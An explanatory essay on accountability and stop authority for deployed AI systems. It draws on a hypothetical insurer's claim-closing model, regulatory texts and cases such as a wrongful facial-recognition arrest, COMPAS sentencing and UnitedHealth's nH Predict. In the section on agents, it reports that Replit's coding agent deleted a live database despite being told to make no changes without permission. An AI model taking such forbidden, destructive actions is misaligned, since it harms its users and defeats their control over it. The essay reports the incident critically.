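# Who owns a deployed AI model's output, and who can shut it down

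## What does it mean to own a model's output, and to be able to shut it down?

In AI governance, owning a model's output means being accountable for it, that is, having to explain why the system produced it, why anyone acted on it, and what will be done for the people it harmed. Copyright in generated text or pictures is a separate legal question. Ownership in this sense is related to the power to shut a system down, because a person who must answer for a system but cannot stop it can do little once harm begins.

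In a hypothetical example, an insurer uses a model to score 2,000 claims a day for missing documents. A low score means that the file looks incomplete. The insurer approved the model only to rank claims for human reviewers, who opened the files and decided what to do with them. Somebody later changed the system so that the 400 lowest-scoring claims each day close automatically, without a reviewer opening them first.

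### Outputs and decisions

An output is anything a model produces, such as a score, a text, a recommendation or an action. A decision is a step, taken by a human or the system, that changes something for a person or a business. At the insurer, the score is an output and closing the claim is a decision. A reviewer used to look at each claim after it was scored and before it was closed, but since the change, a fifth of the day's claims are closed without human review.

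A test of the model's accuracy could miss this entirely, because the scores may be as good as before. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026, attributes model risk largely to the decisions that banks base on a model's output, and warns that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misuses it. The guidance is not binding and excludes generative AI and agents (AI systems that take several steps towards a goal and act through tools with little supervision), but its reasoning also applies to the insurer.

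Legal texts do not always distinguish outputs from decisions. In the European Commission's text of the EU AI Act, *Article 3* lists "decisions" as outputs of an AI system, along with predictions, content and recommendations. This makes sense for a law that covers systems of every design, but it can obscure the point at which a recommendation becomes an act. Under the Australian Government's *Accountability* guidance, by contrast, government agencies should make sure that the agency or the relevant decision-maker remains responsible for a government decision even when AI analysed the data or recommended the result. They should also work out which reviews and acceptance tests apply when the scope of a use changes. The insurer's reviewers were decision-makers in this sense, and the change removed them from 400 files a day.

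The line between an output and a decision is less clear than the definitions suggest. Even the approved use affected claimants, because a claim at the back of a queue waits longer, and a long enough wait begins to resemble a refusal. If an agent sends the payment or deletes the file itself, there is no separate decision after the output.

### Four meanings of "owner"

Staff at the insurer could name four people as the owner of the claims model and all be right. "Owner" can mean the person who works on the system, the person who answers for its results, the person with the power to make decisions about it, or the party that is legally liable for it.

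*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), applies to federally regulated banks and insurers from May 2027. It assigns the model owner the work of coordinating development, deployment and monitoring, and of handling documentation and reporting. A model approver, often a committee, approves the model's use, and model users rely on its outputs for business decisions. The guideline allows one unit to be owner, developer and user at once, but the owner's role does not itself include any power of approval. An insurer's recorded model owner could therefore have never had the right to permit or forbid automatic closures.

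Answering for results, or accountability, is a separate matter. AI researchers still take their definition of it from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a work of public administration about the European Union. Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor, which has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, a person or body that can question the actor and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences. The actor can be an individual or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

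Scholars have argued over whether consequences belong in the definition. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is merely supplying information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because it is broader, covering a ruined career or a veto as well as a fine. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failing and leave parliament to act.

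To pass this test, the insurer needs an accountable owner, meaning a named person who must explain the closures to, say, the board's risk committee, and who stands to lose something if the explanation is poor. A dashboard that displays daily closures would fail, because transparency gives a forum information but does not oblige anyone to explain. Consulting customers before launch would also fail, because accountability in this sense means answering for conduct after the fact.

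The model cannot fill that role. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) applies Bovens's definition to AI systems with many actors and points out that nobody can sue an AI system, punish it or make it feel remorse, although some legal scholars have proposed attaching liability to it. It is less settled whether two people can share the role. The Australian Government's *Standard for accountability* recommends that agencies consider splitting the job of "accountable use case owner" between business and technology areas. The argument for sharing is that neither area knows the whole system. The drawback is that a forum then has two people to question, and each can refer it to the other. A split therefore works only if somebody has written down which part of the result each person answers for.

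Decision rights are the recorded powers to approve a system, change it, override its outputs, pause it, restart it or retire it. Accountability is a separate duty, and an organisation can easily give that duty to one person and the powers to another. It can also divide the powers among several people. An engineer at the insurer may have every right to adjust how the queue sorts claims but no right to approve a new use of the score. The reference point for such questions is the authorised use, meaning the decisions that a system has approval to inform or make, as recorded when the approval was given. OSFI expects institutions to list the "approved uses" of every model that carries more than negligible risk, and to review the model's risk rating when its use changes materially. The insurer's entry would be "ordering the review queue", which would not cover the closures.

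That leaves legal liability, which is the prospect of having to pay compensation, coming under a court order or being punished. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues distinguish it from role, causal and moral responsibility. Role responsibility means the obligations that come with a post, and causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. They ground moral responsibility in answerability, so a person is morally responsible for something if it is fair to ask that person to justify it. Whether the person deserves blame depends on the reasons they can give. The head of claims might have to justify the closures to a regulator, do so with good reasons and keep the job, while the company pays the claimants.

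None of these four kinds of responsibility is a power to decide, so decision rights are worth recording separately. Organizations usually record who does what in a RACI chart, a grid that marks, for each task, who is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. Ryan and colleagues find such charts inadequate for the long supply chains behind machine learning and for establishing liability.

Problems start when the four meanings don't all apply to the same party and nobody notices. Nguyen and colleagues list "ownership without liability", in which a party takes the benefits of an AI system but disclaims responsibility for its harms, among the known barriers to accountability. They also list the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to say who is responsible for it.

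### The teams around a system

Many of those people work in different functions, which are parts of an organisation with their own jobs and measures of success. In most companies, three functions shape an AI system from day to day.

Product staff decide what the system is for, whose work it changes and what happens after it produces an output. At an insurer, they may work in the claims department and will probably be judged on how quickly and cheaply claims are processed. Engineers, including data scientists, build the model or connect a purchased one to the company's other software, monitor its performance and release changes to it. They usually hold the credentials needed to halt it. Lawyers work out which rules apply, negotiate with suppliers, draft what customers read and deal with regulators when something goes wrong. All three groups can sign off on the same system while believing different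 things about what it does.

Risk staff work somewhat separately from the people who build the model. OSFI wants model review to be independent of development, and the Federal Reserve asks for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who have the knowledge, the independence and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. The last condition is easy to neglect, but a reviewer who spots the 400 closures and has no standing can do little more than write a memo. Where a bank uses internal audit, the auditors check whether the whole arrangement works rather than repeating the reviewer's work.

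Security staff control who and what can reach the system, and they run the response to an attack or a leak. OSFI expects institutions to assess cybersecurity risk before deployment. Because security staff are used to cutting off accounts and connections at short notice, they may well be able to stop a system that they did not build and do not use. That ability does not settle whether they have the authority to stop a system that is closing the wrong claims but is not under attack.

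### Providers and deployers

The people involved may also work for different organisations. Under *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. If the insurer bought its claims model, the vendor is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. If the insurer built the model for its own use and runs it under its own name, it is both, because putting a system into service includes "own use".

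Often, a laboratory trains a general-purpose model, a software company builds a claims product on it, and the insurer subscribes to that product. The Act calls the software company a downstream provider. Each of the three can change something that affects the closures, and each can shut off something different. The laboratory can withdraw the model from all its customers, while the insurer can stop only its own use.

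The provider and deployer also keep separate records of what the system is for. The AI Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The authorised use is what the deployer has approved. For example, a vendor's brochure might advertise automatic closure when the insurer has approved only a queue.

### The switch and the right to use it

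A kill switch is the technical means of quickly halting all or part of a system. Stop authority is the recognised right to order or carry out a halt without first asking anyone's permission. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) draws the same distinction between "technical affordances" and "interruption authority". He argues that talk of kill switches makes stopping look like an engineering problem, when much of it is an institutional problem of who may act, on what evidence, and over whose objection.

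The AI Act covers the means of stopping a system and the authority to stop it in separate articles, and mostly assigns them to separate organisations. In the European Commission's text, *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a safe state. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse a single output, for example by reopening one claim without ending all automatic closures. *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend use when it has reason to think that the system presents a risk. This still leaves a gap for Perez, because the Act does not specify who may order the suspension. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since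 July 2026 has moved the start date of these duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, to 2 December 2027.

Many organisations seem unsure how quickly they could shut down an AI system and who has authority over it. ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in IT audit, security and governance, polled more than 3,400 of them. Asked how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56 percent did not know, and 32 percent thought they could do it within an hour. Asked who would be ultimately responsible if a system caused harm, 28 percent named the board or executives, 18 percent the chief information or technology officer and 13 percent the chief information security officer; 20 percent did not know. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, an article on the same poll, reports that 12 percent said their organisation has a documented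 and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. The poll measures only what respondents know, and their colleagues may know more, but respondents are the people others would be likely to call.

Suppose a reviewer at the insurer discovers this evening that some of the claims being closed have complete files. An engineer could perhaps turn off the closing step within minutes and leave the scoring on, so that the 400 claims return to the human queue. This would be a limited shutdown with an obvious fallback, but the engineer may still hesitate, because it looks as if someone senior wanted the closures and the only approval on file is for a queue. The engineer needs to know who authorised the closures and who may stop them tonight.

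## How does a system end up making decisions nobody authorised?

AI systems usually gain the power to make decisions gradually. Several people each make a small change to how staff use an output, and no single change looks big enough to need approval. The insurer's 400 automatic closures could have happened this way, without anyone proposing that a model should close claims.

### From advice to decision

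Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 and approves it to help recruiters decide which applications to read first.

At first, recruiters see a score beside each name. The vendor or the employer's product staff choose how it appears. The same output could be shown as "42" or as a red label reading "poor fit", and the two would affect a reader very differently. The approval covers showing the score, so nobody asks the approver about its wording or colour.

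Then applications double, and the head of recruitment tells the team to read only those that score above 60. This cutoff is a decision about how many good applicants the employer is willing to miss, but the head of recruitment sees it as a way to manage the workload. The model hasn't changed, so nobody runs the checks that would follow if it were retrained or replaced.

The cutoff becomes a default when recruiters complain about rejecting low scorers by hand. An engineer sets the software to send the rejection after three days unless somebody intervenes. A process chart would still show that a recruiter has the power to step in, but a candidate can now be rejected without anyone acting. The change goes through the ordinary software release process, which tests whether the feature works but doesn't check whether the employer approved automatic rejections.

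Recruiters then come under pressure not to disagree with the score. A line manager asks for a written justification whenever a recruiter advances a low-scoring candidate, or starts comparing recruiters by how often they do it. Managers routinely set targets and paperwork without consulting whoever approved the software, and a demand for written reasons can even look like better oversight. But a recruiter who overrides the score has to spend ten minutes on a form and may be blamed for a bad hire, whereas there is little risk in following a score that turns out to be wrong.

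Eventually, review becomes a formality. Nobody makes this change deliberately or records it, so there is nothing to submit for approval. Recruiters with 200 files to clear learn to agree with the scores. Psychologists call excessive reliance on automated advice "automation bias". It is hard to detect from agreement rates alone, because recruiters who accept 99 percent of the scores may be deferring to a poor model or correctly trusting a good one. To find out, the employer could measure how long recruiters spend on each file, or slip in a few applications with scores it knows to be wrong.

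A rule that requires a new review when a model's use changes materially, such as OSFI's, should catch all this, but only if someone recognises the change and reports it. The people involved here thought they were setting a workload rule, closing a software ticket or managing staff. Real systems may skip some of these steps or take them in a different order.

### Robert Dillon's arrest

In Robert Dillon's case, people took every formal step, and there was no automatic default. On 26 August 2024, a sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon, a commercial crabber, at his home in Fort Myers, Florida. The charge was trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. Dillon spent the night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest.

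Dillon sued in June 2026, represented by lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed that July, gives the most detailed account of the investigation, but it contains one side's allegations, not a court's findings.

According to the complaint, a police officer used a phone to photograph surveillance footage playing on a computer screen. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Scott O'Connell, the lead investigator at the Jacksonville Beach police, sent the pictures to nearby forces. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the pictures through a facial recognition system and emailed O'Connell. O'Connell's notes record "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

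Facial recognition systems compare a face with those in a database and return a list of the most similar ones, often with a similarity score for each. A score of 93 percent does not mean a 93 percent chance that two pictures show the same person. If the culprit's picture is not in the database, everyone on the list is the wrong person. The complaint alleges that the sergeant did not tell O'Connell how many other candidates the search had returned, what their scores were or how poor the image was, and did not warn that the result was only a lead.

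Another officer then showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon and said she was completely sure. The ACLU argues that her choice repeated the software's error and was not independent confirmation. The software had selected Dillon for looking like the suspect, while the other five people were chosen for looking like Dillon. A witness trying to find the suspect would therefore tend to pick Dillon, even if Dillon was innocent.

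Other evidence suggested that Dillon was not the suspect. The manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, but Dillon had told O'Connell by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. A search of licence plate readers found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. A judge approved O'Connell's warrant application, which included the 93 percent figure but, the complaint alleges, left out all of this evidence.

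The Jacksonville Beach police had a written limit on this use of facial recognition. Their 2022 order on FACESNXT, a system that police across Florida share, describes the system's results as "strictly investigative leads" and requires the force to determine identity for itself. According to the complaint, the order does not explain how, so an officer could reasonably think a photo lineup was enough.

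The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACESNXT, says that a result is never a "match" and that officers must independently establish probable cause, the legal threshold for an arrest. In a statement reported by Hipos and Yu (2026) in *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful*, the office said that liability for skipping this step "rests solely with any officer who did so". It also pointed to its agreement with the Jacksonville Beach police, which requires officers to be trained before using the system, according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. The office blamed the arrest on "a people problem".

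A training requirement for users may have been little help here because, according to the complaint, O'Connell did not run the search and only received its result by email from another agency. It is also unclear whether the search used the Pinellas system. The original filing, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), said it did and named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant. The amended version drops the sheriff and refers only to a facial recognition database. If the sergeant used some other system, the Jacksonville Beach order offered no guidance on it.

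Pinellas has one way to enforce its rule, because it controls access to FACESNXT. The ACLU of Florida alleged that the office could have made access conditional on safeguards and audits, but did not track what other forces did with their results. Pinellas says proper safeguards were in place. But The Perpetual Line-Up (2016), a Georgetown Law study of police facial recognition, quotes the Pinellas sheriff as answering "No, not really" when asked whether the office audited searches for misuse.

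A police force can do some of this checking itself. North Miami Police Department's rules for the same system, *Face Analysis Comparison & Examination System Next* (2022), require a commander to review searches monthly, audit them quarterly and deactivate the accounts of members who misuse the system. They also forbid using a result as the only basis for probable cause or a warrant. That ban might not have prevented Dillon's arrest, because the warrant application also cited the lineup. Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, describe a stricter rule in Detroit, where officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana has a similar law.

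After the arrest, the agencies disagreed about who had made the decision. The Jacksonville Beach police said that only the State Attorney's Office could decide whether to proceed with a warrant. The sheriff of Jacksonville, whose sergeant had supplied the 93 percent figure, said he would probably kick someone out of his office for offering a facial recognition hit as probable cause.

The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false facial recognition results, including Dillon's. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. The count is probably too low, as *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports another case in Jacksonville that is not on the ACLU's list. The Washington Post, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, found the total impossible to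 know because police and prosecutors rarely disclose using these tools.

In a Kentucky case that is also missing from the list, a federal judge held in November that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The ruling let the lawsuit continue but did not decide it. According to the plaintiff, that police force also had a policy of treating results only as leads. Dillon's case raises the harder question of whether a lineup built around the software's suggestion counts as corroboration.

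### COMPAS in the courtroom

The officers in Dillon's case at least had a policy that covered arrests. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool from Northpointe (now Equivant), came to be used for a kind of decision its developers had not designed it for. It estimates a person's risk of reoffending from their criminal record and answers to a questionnaire, and was originally meant to help corrections departments decide what treatment and supervision offenders needed.

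In Wisconsin, corrections staff attached COMPAS results to the presentence report, a background document judges read before sentencing. The scores could therefore reach the courtroom without a judge requesting or approving a sentencing tool.

Eric Loomis's case tested this practice. Prosecutors charged Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse in 2013. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The presentence report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The judge still cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision, in ruling out probation, and sentenced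 him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued on appeal that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept its method secret, that the score described groups rather than him, and that it improperly considered gender. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may consider a score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can safely serve a sentence in the community. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Presentence reports must also carry warnings, including one that Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing.

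These limits are binding, but it is hard to tell whether a judge has followed them. Loomis's judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. That may well be true, but a judge who has seen a "high risk" rating can nearly always find support for a long sentence in the offence and the criminal record, so the stated reasons are little evidence of the score's effect.

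Another Wisconsin case offers more direct evidence. *Machine Bias* (2016), by Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, describes the sentencing of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The judge saw Zilly's COMPAS scores, rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail, and imposed two years in state prison. At a later hearing, Tim Brennan, one of the tool's creators, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without COMPAS.

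Supporters of risk scores point out that judges have always had to predict who will reoffend, often by intuition, and that a tested tool might do it better. That is a reasonable argument for approving a tool for sentencing after testing it for that purpose, but it does not justify introducing one without that approval by attaching its scores to a report.

### nH Predict and UnitedHealth

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, acquired nH Predict when it bought naviHealth in 2020. The software compares a patient with records of earlier patients to estimate how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital, including how many days in a nursing home. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide for staff, care providers and families, and that the company does not use it to make coverage decisions. It says those decisions follow the criteria of Medicare, the US public health insurance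 programme for older people, and the terms of the member's plan.

The estates of two former members sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used the predictions to override doctors and end coverage early, knowing that very few patients would appeal. They also say that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed, and present this as the model's error rate. That inference goes too far, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But the reversals do suggest that a careful review would have overturned many of the denials.

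A report by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT, also from November 2023, suggests how nH Predict's estimates could have become decisions. They reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers told staff to keep nursing home stays within 3 percent of the length the software had estimated, and later tightened the target to 1 percent. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. If this is right, UnitedHealth could truthfully call the software a guide even though the target made its estimates very hard for staff to ignore.

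In October 2024, a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had denied 22.7 percent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2022, up from 10.9 percent in 2020. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but nH Predict may not have caused it, because the company was also changing other parts of its review process in those years.

Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims in February 2025, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and a court doesn't need to interpret Medicare's rules to check whether the company did what it promised. The case then moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The ruling did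 not settle whether nH Predict caused the denials.

### Why the written limits failed

| Case | What the limit said | Who could enforce it | Why it did not hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon | Facial recognition results are leads, and police must determine identity themselves | Police supervisors, prosecutors and the judge who signed the warrant; Pinellas, by withdrawing access to its own system | Allegedly, no supervisor reviewed the warrant application, and the judge did not see the evidence in Dillon's favour |
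| COMPAS | Scores are not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long | The sentencing judge, then the appeal courts | The judge had the score before deciding, and an appeal court could review only the stated reasons |
| nH Predict | The tool is a guide, and clinical staff and physicians decide | UnitedHealth's managers, Medicare's regulator, and members through appeals and lawsuits | Allegedly, staff targets punished departures from the estimate, and few members appealed |

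All three limits describe how much weight people should give an output, which others can't easily observe. A police supervisor can check whether a warrant application contains evidence from outside the facial recognition search, but can't easily check whether an officer treated the result as a lead. The Detroit rule is stronger because it specifies a combination of evidence that is not enough, and a supervisor or prosecutor can apply it by reading the file.

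Rules against using an output as the "sole" basis for a decision are also easy to satisfy, because almost any second piece of evidence will do, even one that depends on the output, like the lineup in Dillon's case.

The people best placed to enforce the limits often had little reason to check whether they were being followed. A manager who has set a target for shorter stays is unlikely to investigate whether staff are following the software too closely. Patients, defendants and suspects have a much stronger motive, but they may not know that an AI system was involved, and they usually find out only after the harm. UnitedHealth's promise about physicians was more useful than most such statements because it was in a contract, so members could sue over it.

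### How agents add another route

In each of these cases, a person had to act before the output had consequences, even if that person did little more than agree. An agent can act without waiting for a person. A company might let an agent answer customers' emails about late deliveries, with instructions to "resolve complaints quickly and keep customers happy". Whoever wrote this was probably thinking of apologies and tracking numbers. When a customer demands compensation, the agent has to interpret the instruction, and its interpretation becomes the company's decision as soon as it sends a reply promising to pay.

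The agent's abilities depend on its tools, the connections that let it search a database, send a message or make a payment. Suppose an administrator later connects it to the refund system so that it can tell customers whether their money is on its way. If the connection also allows the agent to issue refunds, it can now spend the company's money. The model and its instructions have not changed, and the approval on file still describes an agent that answers emails. A register of agents and their tools would show the change only if someone updated it.

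An agent can gain new access without anyone changing the agent itself. Many agents work through an employee's account or a shared service account, so when an IT department gives that account access to another folder or system, the agent gets it too. Tools that are harmless separately can also be risky in combination. An agent that can read customer records and send email can disclose those records, even if the company approved each tool after a sensible review.

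Requiring a new approval for every tool would close part of this gap, but it could easily recreate the problem of the overworked recruiters, with approvers passing dozens of requests a week with little scrutiny. It makes more sense to focus approvals on tools that can spend money, delete data or contact people outside the organisation, and on changes to the accounts that agents use.

Written instructions to an AI agent are a weak substitute for limits on its access. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no further changes without permission. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate live databases from those its agent uses during development.

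## Why do legal, engineering and product teams believe different things about the same system?

The insurer's model could go on closing 400 claims a day for months even if lawyers, engineers and product staff had all checked it carefully, because they would have checked different things. Each team could be right about the document or measurement it had checked.

### What each team at the insurer knows

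Suppose that before launch, the lawyers reviewed a short description of the tool, in which a model would sort incoming claims and a reviewer would open every file. They asked whether the company could use the data, whether the sorting put some claimants at a disadvantage, and whether a human would make the decision. The answer to the last question was yes. If asked today, they will describe the tool as one that assists human reviewers, and they have the paperwork to support that.

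The engineers tested how well the model ranks claims. A common method is to pair complete and incomplete files from old claims with known outcomes, and count how often the model gives the incomplete file the lower score. If it does so 95 times in 100, it ranks well. That result is little help in deciding whether the insurer should close the 400 lowest-scoring claims. If only 250 of the day's 2,000 claims have documents missing, a model that ranks perfectly will put those 250 at the bottom of the list, and the software will close them along with 150 complete files. A better model would not prevent this, because the mistake is closing a fixed number of claims. The test also doesn't measure whether an incomplete file should be closed at all, when it may need only a letter asking for the missing page.

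Product staff know the system closes claims, because they run automatic closing as a feature. Their managers judge the feature on average handling time. If the 400 claims would have taken reviewers about as long as the rest, closing them automatically cuts the average by roughly a fifth, and a wrongly closed claim lowers it as much as a correctly closed one. Complaints may go to another department, and a reopened claim may be counted as a new one. Product staff may also believe the lawyers approved the feature, because the lawyers approved "the claims model".

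Together, the teams know enough to spot the problem. Product staff know that claims close without review, engineers know that they tested only the ranking, and lawyers know that their advice assumed a reviewer. But each fact seems unremarkable to the people who know it, so they have little reason to mention it to the other teams.

### Why the beliefs diverge

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. The studies deal with efforts to make AI fair, transparent and safe, a broader subject than what a team thinks a system does, but many of the obstacles are the same.

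People from different professions struggle to explain their work to each other. According to the review, data scientists and engineers often lack training in presenting test results to business managers and compliance staff. People with backgrounds in law, ethics or design struggle to turn a policy into something an engineer can build. Interview studies from 2021 to 2024 repeatedly found product managers and compliance staff who felt unprepared for this. Generative AI seems to have made it harder, because non-technical staff find it more opaque than older models that sort things into categories.

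Teams may not notice this kind of misunderstanding. A lawyer at the insurer might ask whether a human is involved in every decision, and an engineer might say yes because a reviewer can reopen any closed claim.

Good records would help, but for a long time many companies hardly kept them. An early field study in the review, by Passi and Jackson, found that teams had not properly documented how they prepared their data or chose their measures of success, which made the test results ambiguous and the model's outputs hard to explain. More recent studies describe a real improvement, and some companies include good documentation in employees' performance targets. But Deng and colleagues report that standards differ between teams, that it is often unclear who should maintain the documents, and that staff struggle to keep them current when models change quickly.

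That last difficulty affects approvals too. The insurer's lawyers approved the system once, but engineers may retrain the model every month and product staff may adjust the workflow every week. As with the recruitment software, a new review depends on somebody recognising that a change matters. The engineers and product staff making the changes may never have read the legal advice or known that it assumed there would be a reviewer.

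A team can also miss harm because of what it measures, even if its measurements are up to date. Deng and colleagues found that tools for responsible AI focus on evaluating model outputs and neglect other stages of development, including choosing what problem to solve.

Finally, each team may assume that another has done the checking. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose employers used AI in their core business. Ten described departments that worked in isolation or communicated poorly, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Eleven thought their industry relied too much on good faith and assumptions. Some said that departments did not want responsibility for AI compliance, especially documentation, and believed another department should ensure it.

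Interviewees in cybersecurity and data analysis talked mainly about weaknesses in the systems, while those in jobs such as marketing and business development tended to place accountability with outside suppliers or the compliance department. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, and McCormack and colleagues found participants through their own professional networks. They interviewed no machine learning engineers, so the technical views come from people who mostly do not build models.

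Some companies have tried to bring the teams together. Three of the 15 interviewees mentioned AI councils or steering committees, and the larger review describes companies setting up boards with members from several functions. Researchers have also designed impact assessment forms with developers and compliance specialists. It is hard to know how much any of this helps, because 106 of the 161 studies used interviews, while only three observed and questioned people while they worked and two ran controlled experiments. This research is therefore better evidence of what employees find difficult than of how often teams disagree about a system.

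### Guardrails or gatekeepers

Product managers might seem well placed to reconcile these beliefs because they work with all the other teams. They set priorities, allocate resources and prepare products for release. In earlier research, engineers and professional ethicists described them as gatekeepers who had to be convinced before a company would act on an ethical concern.

For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product roles in several countries. About half of the respondents were product managers, and most of the others worked in product marketing, design or engineering. All used generative AI in their work or were building it into products. Google funded the research.

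The interviewees mostly saw themselves as "guardrails" whose job was to uphold standards set by senior managers, and they thought somebody else had the authority to make the hard ethical decisions. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that specialist teams had already dealt with the ethical questions. One, whom the researchers call Peter, described the many teams involved before a launch and said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

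Smith and colleagues ask who makes the final decision if engineers think product managers do and product managers think their superiors do. At the insurer, everyone involved can believe they are respecting someone else's decision when nobody has made one. An engineer with doubts about the closures might keep quiet because the product manager wanted them. The product manager might take the lawyers' approval and a director's enthusiasm for faster claims as permission. The director may have seen only a slide about handling time.

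In the survey, 76.57 percent said that a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like was a challenge for them or their team. This option was about what responsible use involves, not who is responsible. A separate option, unclear expectations or relevance to the respondent's own role, drew only 17.16 percent. The 76.57 percent and the 27.39 percent who ticked "none" add up to more than 100 percent, so either some respondents ticked "none" along with a challenge or the table contains a mistake. The interviews are better evidence that people pass responsibility along.

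A product manager might also have a reason not to investigate. Another interviewee, Jae, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Asking the lawyers to look again at automatic closures risks delaying the feature and is unlikely to earn the product manager a promotion.

The researchers then examined which working conditions were associated with responsible practices, such as protecting private data, testing for bias, auditing AI tools, and adversarial testing (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They used logistic regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and controlled for company size and industry. Leadership commitment to responsible AI was associated with 1.94 to 4.42 times the odds of these practices, depending on the practice. Having a company policy on generative AI was associated with odds ranging from 2.20 times as high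 for audits to 14.44 times as high for adversarial testing.

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying the odds by 14.44 doesn't multiply the probability by 14.44. If 3 percent of people without a policy did adversarial testing, their odds would be 3 to 97. Multiplying those odds by 14.44 gives a probability of about 31 percent, roughly ten times the original. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of probabilities is wider for common practices.

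These are associations, and they could arise without a policy causing anyone to test. A company that takes AI risks seriously, or has a demanding regulator, may write a policy and hire testers at the same time. A team that already tests may persuade the company to write down what it does. People who do this work are also more likely to know that a policy exists, and the survey relied on the same person to report both the policy and the testing. Smith and colleagues suggest that companies may introduce some policies and practices together. It is plausible that committed leaders make colleagues more likely to agree about what a system is for, because staff feel freer to raise doubts, but the survey did not measure such agreement.

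### What Microsoft said Copilot was for

Companies rarely publish what their teams believe about a product, but they publish descriptions of it for different purposes. Microsoft's descriptions of Copilot, its AI assistant, have been hard to reconcile.

Microsoft (2025) told consumers that Copilot was "for entertainment purposes only" and that they should not rely on it for important advice. That description, from terms of use that took effect in October 2025, fits poorly with what the software can do. In the same revision, Microsoft added terms for shopping through Copilot and for "Actions", tasks that Copilot carries out on a user's behalf. Users were "solely responsible" for those actions and their results.

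Microsoft describes the product quite differently to users. Its August 2026 transparency note on Copilot for individuals presents the product as a way to get from an idea to "finished work" (Microsoft, 2026). One feature, Cowork, creates documents, sends email and schedules meetings, with the user approving sensitive actions first. The note also warns that Copilot makes mistakes and asks users to check its answers before acting on them. These warnings are compatible with the promise of finished work, because a tool can be both useful and unreliable, but the word "entertainment" doesn't fit that promise.

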